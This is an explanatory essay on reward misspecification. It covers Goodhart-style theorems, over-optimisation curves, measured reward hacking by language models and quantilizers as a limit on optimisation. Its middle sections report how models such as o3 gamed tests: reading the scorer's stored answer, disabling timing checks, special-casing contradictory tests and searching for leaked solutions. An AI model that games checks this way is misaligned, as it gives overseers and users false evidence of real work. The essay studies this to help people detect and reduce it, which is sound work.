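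The theorem assumes that trading off attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. Without diminishing returns, leaving an attribute out of the reward can be harmless. For example, if intended value is A + B and the resource limit is A + B ≤ 10, a robot that maximises A alone can swap any amount of B for an equal amount of A, and the total stays at 10.

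One remedy is to make the robot keep every attribute the proxy omits at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in intended value. But a designer who can't list everything that matters will also struggle to say what must stay fixed. Another remedy is to revise the proxy as the world changes. In the example, the proxy should reward revenue and engagement at the start, when they are scarce, but not after the second row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

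### Following the edges of the occupancy set

An occupancy measure gives the share of discounted time an agent spends in each situation. These shares add up to one, so the agent can spend more time in one situation only by spending less in others. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this constraint to explain why intended value can rise and then fall during training.

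The occupancy measures of all policies fill a shape with flat faces, and training moves through this shape. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow the path along which the proxy return rises fastest. Inside the shape, this path is a straight line in the proxy's direction, and intended value also rises along it if the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to bend and continue along the face, where intended value may start to fall.

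For example, suppose training increases the time a policy spends in two situations by x and y percentage points. Each point of x or y adds 1 to the proxy return. Each point of x adds 3 to the intended value, while each point of y subtracts 1. The environment limits x to 1 and y to 4.

| Point on the path | x | y | Change in proxy return | Change in intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
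| Limit on x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Limit on y | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Both returns rise until x reaches its limit, so a designer who watched only this stretch would have no reason to doubt the proxy. After that, the agent can raise the proxy return only through y, which lowers the intended value. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy return rises more slowly per unit of distance. The risk therefore grows with optimisation, even though the angle between the two rewards never changes.

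The slowdown also provides a warning that a designer can measure. Let φ be the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction could be anywhere within θ of the proxy's, moving along the path is safe for every possible true reward only if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. For θ below 90 degrees, Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training as soon as

(increase in U) / (distance moved in occupancy space) < sin θ × ‖r‖

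where ‖r‖ is the rate at which the proxy return rises on the unobstructed path. In the example, ‖r‖ is 1.41 and θ is about 63 degrees, so the threshold is 1.26. Beyond the limit on x, the rate drops to 1 and the rule stops training there, with the intended value at its highest point on the path.

The rule is strict when the proxy is poor. For the can-collecting robot with a rescue penalty of 1, θ is about 71 degrees, so the rule would stop training once the path had turned by more than 19 degrees. With no rescue penalty, θ is about 123 degrees, so moving in the proxy's direction from inside the shape lowers the intended value from the first step.

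Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated decision processes. They made proxies at different distances from each true reward by blending it with an unrelated random one, then increased the optimisation pressure. Intended value rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger when the discount factor was higher. Because the proxies were random blends, the 19.3 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often rewards written by people fail in this way.

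Early stopping prevented the drop in every case, but it often stopped too soon. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10 per cent in the random decision processes to 44 per cent in the cliff environments. Losses varied widely, and the median in the random decision processes was only about 0.1 per cent. The rule has to prevent a fall in every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it stops when any one would fall, even if most would still rise. It also needs an upper bound on θ, which the designer might estimate from expert judgements of sample behaviour. If the bound is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

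### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer must specify for full optimisation to be safe. In their model, the designer's true reward gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, so the model doesn't cover training that judges actions directly, such as imitation of human behaviour.

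They define performance as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold v, which lies between the values achieved by two robots. The first is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. It is useless but does little harm, so its value is high. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward. Its value is low because it would do everything in its power to bring about outcomes that may look nothing like the world people know.

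The main theorem states that if the agent performs at or above v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × KL(v, b)

bits of information about the true reward. The number b is the average true reward that results from optimising the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. KL(v, b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability b, and it grows as b approaches zero. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for.

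A simple case shows why p matters so much. All outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. Only one group will be possible, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, and each group requires its own information. Here p is one in a million, so the designer needs a million times as much information as for a single group.

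How alarming the result is depends on numbers nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes. But with v = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = 0.000001, the bound is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A large set of human judgements could easily contain that much, although the theorem doesn't imply that it would be enough.

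The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a blackout a minute later. A second version relaxes this assumption by letting all outcomes in a group share the same reward, and p becomes the probability of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes may all be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for narrow groups but much less so for a broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt", which a capable agent could reach in most environments. If the designer's preferences depend mainly on such broad groups, the factor 1/p is small and most of the difficulty disappears.

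Another assumption is that the designer's preferences are statistically independent of what the environment makes possible. This is doubtful too, because people form many of their preferences in the world they live in. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, but they acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy systems with fixed parameters. Such systems don't explicitly maximise a reward once deployed, and it is an open question whether they behave as if they did.

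An imperfect proxy can still be useful despite this theorem. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure give better results than uninformed behaviour. They limit the pressure by penalising KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The proof requires only that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't give the size of the improvement, which could be tiny, or a way for the designer to find the right level of pressure without knowing the true reward.

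## Measured gaps between reward and intended outcome

Measuring the gap between proxy reward and intended value requires knowing both, and developers usually know only the proxy. Some researchers therefore choose a true reward themselves, train agents on a flawed version of it, and record both. The training rewards of commercial language models are mostly secret, so outsiders instead give the models tasks where some ways of scoring well plainly break the rules.

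Such tasks usually expose a faulty evaluation score, which misleads people about a trained model but doesn't change what the model learns, as a faulty training reward would. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. Cheating on those tests is therefore only indirect evidence about training, since it suggests that cheating was rewarded on similar tasks during training.

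### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. The largest policies they trained had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored each policy with a true reward that they had not used in training.

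| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | – |
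| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | – |
| Riverraid | Reward for surviving with few shots replaces game score | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, cars join a busy highway from a side road, and the proxy reward is average speed. The smaller policies let their car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Policies above a certain size stopped the car before the merge. The far more numerous highway cars then never had to brake, so average speed rose, but average commute time also rose because the stopped car's passengers were stuck. The smaller policies' behavior gave little reason to expect this.

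Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between proxy and true reward in every environment they checked except the one where the proxy replaced commute time with speed. The correlation usually stayed high even for fully trained policies, so a poor correlation doesn't explain most of these failures.

Still, higher proxy reward brought the intended result in several tasks. In Riverraid, larger policies trained to survive without shooting also scored more points in the ordinary game, because flying well kept the plane alive and carried it past more checkpoints. Some agents instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. The other Riverraid proxy did no harm as policies grew, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Whether a proxy counts as harmless can therefore depend on whether a study increases policy size or training time.

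Pan and colleagues wrote these rewards to study failure, so five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often rewards fail. The insulin case is also debatable. Larger policies reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They counted as failures only because the true reward was the expected cost to a patient short of money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. A designer who put health first would probably prefer the larger policies.

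*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) covers many more cases, 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, but doesn't provide a reliable rate either. Experts labelled only 2,156 of the episodes. For the rest, Shihab and colleagues relied on agreement among their own detectors, which they acknowledge is circular. They also built three of the environments to provoke hacking.

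Sudden failures would matter less if designers could detect them without access to the true reward. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted, moderately good policy. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but each performed close to chance or worse on at least one of the five tasks.

More capable agents don't always hack more, because capability can help an agent earn the reward honestly as well as find exploits. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a language model earns reward for claiming that a statement is derivable, or that code is correct, whether or not the claim is true. The honest alternative is to produce a certificate that a verifier can check. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less, the reverse of the pattern in the traffic task.

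### Over-optimisation curves

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people. The scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model represent the intended value V. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

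They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward and training changes the model. They measured how far each method moved the answers from the base distribution D by the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score, counted from zero at the start:

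Best-of-n: V = d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: V = d × (α − β log d)

The bracket is the average gain in V per unit of distance. For best-of-n, α is this average at the start, and β is how much it falls with each further unit. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the average falls only with the logarithm of d, so the decline is more gradual. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the proxy.

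With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, best-of-n sampling gives these scores:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, the decline is slow. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 147 loses 5 per cent of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues proposed the shape of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000 and found that it still fitted.

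Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

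Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Compared at equal proxy scores, the two methods had much more similar curves, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore useful for measuring how hard a single method optimises, but poor for comparing different methods.

Language model size mattered less than one might expect from the traffic results. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is evidence against a general rule that larger policies exploit a proxy more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

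These experiments measure the gap between a proxy reward model and a "gold" reward model, and people's judgments may differ from both. Human judges sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out this source of error. The experiments also can't detect errors that the proxy and gold models share, so the real gap could be larger.

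Later work found the same rise and fall with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged which answers were better, the reinforcement learning formula predicted win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, did about as well, so the results support a rise and fall without determining its exact form. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse, so the proxy's bias toward long answers can't fully explain it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and notes that it can begin before the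 first pass through the training data is complete.

How much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the intended values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons, a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move from the base distribution only up to a limit on KL divergence. The gain in intended value is then at most

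σ × √(2 × min{KL limit, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum reflects how selective the policy can be, and the second reflects how much the designer knows. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the designer has no information about the rest. At best, the policy picks the top answer of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only like the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once the KL limit exceeds the second term, loosening the limit further can't raise this upper bound.

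Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak and one in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. With noisy preference labels, log M fitted slightly better for that proxy.

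It is much clearer that extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns, since straight-line fits in √M and M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained only 80 and 57 per cent of the variation in peak gain. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40 per cent. A designer would get that increase only by stopping optimisation at the peak, which Aouad and colleagues found using the gold score, and a designer wouldn't have that score. They also did not train a policy or test human preferences.

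### Training language models on tests

Developers also train language models on programming tasks, where the reward depends on passing a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for the intended outcome, which is a program that does what the task asks.

Researchers can show directly what a faulty training reward does by running the training themselves. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, and two versions of it that had already undergone character training. The researchers trained all three in coding environments with known loopholes, and measured hacking before and after on held-out tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent reward hacking. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* covers three other behaviours that a flawed training signal can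 teach: favouring an evaluation metric over the quality of a chat response, writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, and overwriting the grading function.

Rewards other than tests also fail in this way. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained small language models against imperfect verifiers and logged both the reward and an exact check of the models' work. The exploits included padding, an old trick that needs little capability.

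When hacking takes over also matters to developers. *SimHack* (2026) defines its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hack. Selecting training prompts predicted to contribute less to hacking delayed it and improved how well the model performed the task without hacking. Exploits can therefore reduce a model's real skill as well as inflate its reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) likewise tries to predict which flaws in a language-model judge will be exploited during training, so that developers can screen the judge before using it.

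The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is one of the few reports in which developers describe the problem in their own training. They ran each submitted program in a separate environment, so that the model couldn't tamper with the tests, and removed later versions of the code that might contain the answer. A second model inspected programs that passed, and those it judged to be hacks earned no reward. These precautions show which failures the developers thought worth guarding against, but not how often the model hacked.

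METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking also rewards hacks that the monitor misses. A fall in detected hacking therefore doesn't prove that the reward has become more faithful to the intended outcome.

### Cheating on evaluations

METR reports that it asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The test compared the program's output with a correct answer that the scoring system had already computed. o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate. The program appeared to run almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered no in all ten trials.

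A model can evidently describe the intended outcome correctly and still act against it. In this respect, o3 differs from the agent that steered a boat around a lagoon in CoastRunners, which had no concept of what a race was for. On other tasks, though, o3 consistently answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

Hacking was much more common on some tasks than on others. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually occurred in every run. RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring function, which may have made loopholes easier to notice and exploit. Its tasks may also be harder. METR thinks it could have missed many hacks, because each of its two detection methods missed some that the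 other caught.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easier to count in *ImpossibleBench* by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. They told models to follow the description and not to change the tests, so any program that passes must have broken the instructions.

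OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of these tasks when they were drawn from SWE-bench, which uses large software projects, and contained one wrong test. It passed 54 per cent when each task contained two contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench with one wrong test, it passed only 2.9 per cent. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to more cheating.

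None of these tasks can be passed honestly, so models should cheat less in ordinary work, where most tasks are solvable. The rates also depend on how the instructions are worded. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt but 1 per cent under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. For o3, the rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

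METR, by contrast, found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one of its tasks. The strict prompt may have worked better partly because it gave the model something else to do. Zhong and colleagues' results on SWE-bench are consistent with this. A stricter prompt alone lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 66 to 54 per cent, but when the model could also end a task by flagging it for a person, the rate fell to 9 per cent. This option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

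Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent. A developer who looked only at pass rates would see both increases as improvements.

Models also search for existing solutions when none are available. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested recent coding models on 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task, after removing every trace of the later versions that contained the solutions. Nearly every model still searched for the solution in the project's history or elsewhere on the machine. These searches were rare on easy problems and usually began after legitimate attempts had stalled.

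Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. The precautions in the *Beam Model Technical Report* show that developers take such leaks seriously, but outsiders can't inspect the environments that trained most of these models. Gui also counts attempts rather than successes, and some of the behaviour he classes as most serious, such as listing installed software, could be innocent. In August 2026, METR reported a related pattern in an OpenAI security evaluation, where agents seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked.

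### Scores that depend on how one counts

Cheating can make a measurement nearly useless even when evaluators detect it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated:

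| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success gives an estimate at least 24 times as high as counting it as failure. Neither is obviously right. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate what the model can do. Excluding runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

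An evaluation score can also be wrong without any cheating. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, partly because of growing contamination (models' prior exposure to the material). By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* had withdrawn the recommendation. In an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, AI agents under human supervision identified 200 as broken, and software engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

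Some faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct programs, because they require details that the instructions never mention. Others raise scores by checking too little and accepting incomplete programs, which the engineers identified as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, and the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for that reason.

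Within eight months, the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would reach at most 70 per cent. At least 10 of the 80 percentage points must therefore come from broken tasks, so the best model passed at least a third of them. Some of those passes may be correct programs that also satisfied a faulty test, but they can't be distinguished by score from incomplete work or copied answers. Most of the rise could still be genuine progress, since the sound tasks must account for at least 50 of the 80 points.

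## Quantilization and its cost guarantee

A designer who can't see when a proxy stops helping can instead limit optimisation in advance by restricting how far behaviour may depart from behaviour they already trust. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the AI safety institute MIRI, proposed such a method in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, written in 2015 and published in 2016 through AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and might accidentally crash the market because its reward counts only the money it makes.

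### The algorithm

A quantilizer makes one choice from a set of options, which may be single actions, plans or whole policies. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a base distribution D that gives each option a probability, for example the probability that a person would pick it.
2. Rank the options by proxy return U.
3. Go down the ranking from the top and keep options until their combined probability under D reaches q.
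4. Pick one of the kept options at random, in proportion to D.

An option x above the cut-off therefore has probability D(x)/q, and an option below it has probability zero. An option on the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

Suppose a delivery robot has four routes, which human drivers take with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, listed from lowest proxy return to highest. With q = 0.1, the robot samples from the top 10% of this distribution, ranked by proxy return. The highest-return route makes up 0.05 of that 0.1 and the second-highest makes up the other 0.05, so the robot takes each of them half the time. The highest-return route is therefore ten times as likely as it was among human drivers.

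The fraction q is a share of D's probability, not a measure of how close a plan's score is to the maximum. Suppose a glitch gives one plan a proxy return of 1,000 and every other plan scores below 100. Only the glitched plan is within 10 per cent of the maximum, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still choose from the top tenth of ordinary behaviour, where that plan may have only a tiny share of the probability.

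At q = 1, the quantilizer keeps every option and so imitates D. As q approaches zero, it picks the option with the highest proxy return among those with nonzero probability under D. An unrestricted maximiser could also pick options outside that set.

A designer who can sample from D can easily build a rough quantilizer by drawing 1,000 options, ranking them, and picking one at random from the top 100. Taking the best of n draws is a similar method. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) ranked recorded demonstrations by proxy return and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction. He notes that the limited sample and the imperfect imitation both add errors that the theory doesn't cover. In a reader discussion at Forethought, a research organisation, one contributor said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

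### Why the expected cost is bounded

Let C(x) be the hidden cost of option x, which is zero if the proxy doesn't overrate it. Let k be the average hidden cost under D, and let Q(x) be the probability that the quantilizer picks x. The guarantee takes three lines:

1. Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every option x, by construction.
2. Multiplying by C(x), which is never negative, and adding up over all options gives E_Q[C] ≤ E_D[C]/q = k/q.
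3. V(x) ≥ U(x) − C(x), so E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q.

The expected hidden cost is at most ten times its value under D when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01. The quantilizer thus puts a cap of 1/q on a ratio like the earlier K, which measured how far a policy strayed from the data.

The proof makes no assumption about how the errors relate to the proxy return or how heavy their tail is. It also covers cases where selecting on the proxy is worse than choosing at random. In the earlier example with careful and reckless plans, an agent that searched enough plans chose a reckless one worth −10. About one plan in 1,600 is both reckless and overrated. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks such a plan one time in 160 and a careful plan worth 0 otherwise, so its expected value is about −0.06. But q has to be large enough, because at q = 0.0005 the quantilizer keeps only overrated reckless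 plans and its expected value is −10.

### A worked example

Suppose a thousand plans are equally likely under D and have proxy returns spread evenly from 0 to 100. The proxy is right about all of them except the top one, which hides a cost of 1,000. The average hidden cost is then k = 1,000/1,000 = 1. The top fraction q of the plans has an average proxy return of about 100(1 − q/2), so

guaranteed value = 100(1 − q/2) − k/q

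| q | Average proxy return | Limit on expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.14 raises the proxy return much faster than it raises the cost limit. Below q = 0.14, the proxy return barely rises while the cost limit keeps growing. In the last row, only the top plan remains, so the quantilizer acts exactly as a maximiser would.

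Setting the slope of the formula to zero gives the best choice, q = √(k/50), as long as that is no more than 1.

| Average hidden cost k | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 98.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 55.3 |
| 50 or more | 1 | 50 − k |

A hundredfold increase in k raises the best q tenfold. Once k reaches 50, the best guarantee comes from imitation, with no selection on the proxy. Above 50, even imitation has a negative guarantee, so the system should do nothing if it has that option at a value of 0.

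The rule behind the table holds for any spread of proxy returns. Adding one more plan at the bottom of the kept set raises the guaranteed value if the plan's proxy return is above the current guaranteed value, and lowers it if the return is below. The best cut-off is therefore where the two are equal. For k = 1, the plan at the cut-off has a proxy return of 85.9, the same as the guaranteed value.

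In this example the guarantee is exact, because the top plan has all the cost. In other cases it can be extremely pessimistic. If every plan hid a cost of 1, k would still be 1, but the expected cost would be 1 at any q and a maximiser would get 99. A designer who knows only the average k can't tell these two cases apart and has to prepare for the worse one.

### Why no other strategy does better

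Taylor also proved that if a designer knows only that hidden costs are non-negative and average k under D, no strategy has a higher expected proxy return than a quantilizer with the same worst-case expected cost.

The reason is that any strategy S, which picks option x with probability S(x), does worst when the option with the largest S(x)/D(x) has a cost of k/D(x) and every other option has a cost of zero. The average cost under D is still k, but under S it is k × S(x)/D(x). Keeping the worst-case cost down to k/q therefore requires S(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every option. The quantilizer gets the most proxy return within that ceiling by giving the best option as much probability as the ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

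If S ever picks an option that D never picks, the ratio is infinite and the possible cost has no limit. Carey applies this to continuous choices, such as a steering angle, where every exact value has probability zero under D. Any method that settles on a single value therefore has no cost guarantee, including one that chooses the action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations.

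Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can treat the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward, maximise its best estimate of intended value, and still do almost as badly as possible, even when at most two states have corrupted rewards. With true rewards between 0 and 1 and a hundred states where corruption is possible, its long-run regret can reach 0.99 per step. The agent cannot learn which states are corrupt, so it settles in whichever state looks best on the evidence, which may be a corrupt one. An agent that instead picked at random from 50 good-looking states would land in one of the two corrupt states at most 4 per cent of the time.

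The optimality theorem assumes that the designer doesn't know where the errors are, and it is relevant only to the extent that this is true. Without such knowledge, a quantilizer gains nothing by skipping the very top of the ranking, where one might expect the glitches to be, and sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. The cost could just as well come from a plan at the 90th percentile, so the limit stays at ten times k while the average proxy return falls. A designer who has good reason to think that the errors cluster at the top should exclude it. In the worked example, someone who knew about the thousandth plan would exclude it and take the next one, for a value of nearly 100.

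### Where D comes from

The guarantee is relative to D, so most of the safety has to come from choosing D well. The simplest D makes every option equally likely. The guarantee in *Quantilizers* is too weak to help with such a D if useful behaviour needs many correct steps. If a robot has to make 20 choices in a row and only one of four commands works each time, a random sequence succeeds about once in a trillion tries. A quantilizer that reliably succeeds then needs a q of about one in a trillion, which raises the cost limit to about a trillion times k.

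Under a uniform D, how normal a kind of behaviour counts as also depends only on how many options are of that kind. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses a quantilizer with a uniform D, among other decision rules. If most available plans leave the agent in control of more resources than it needs, a plan drawn at random from the top of such a D will often do so too.

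MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them. The quantilizer is then a compromise between a person and a maximiser, and strange shortcuts remain rare because people rarely take them. In practice, D would have to be a model trained on human behaviour, and such a model does not match that behaviour exactly. A language model has also learned from fiction and malicious text, so the unlikely outputs that a quantilizer with a small q searches among may include things no careful employee would do.

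### Objections

Even a good D may include rare disasters. If one human plan in 10,000 ends in a serious accident and the proxy ranks those plans in its top tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses one of them once in 1,000 times. The bound permits this because it limits expected cost without excluding any particular outcome. Whether this tenfold increase in risk is acceptable depends on the harm, since an office could tolerate it for spilt cans but not for injuries.

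MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. People's actions may be fine on average because large benefits offset large harms. But k includes only the harms, and a quantilizer may multiply them without keeping the benefits.

The complaint that nobody knows k is harder to answer. In the worked example, all the cost comes from one plan in a thousand. A designer who carefully examined 100 random plans would miss it about 90 per cent of the time and conclude that k was zero. A designer who examined 3,000 would still miss it about 5 per cent of the time.

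How much does a wrong guess matter? Suppose k is really 1 and the designer sets q to suit their own estimate of it.

| Designer's estimate of k | q chosen | Value actually guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | −124 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 28.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 75.4 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.14 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 75.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 49 |

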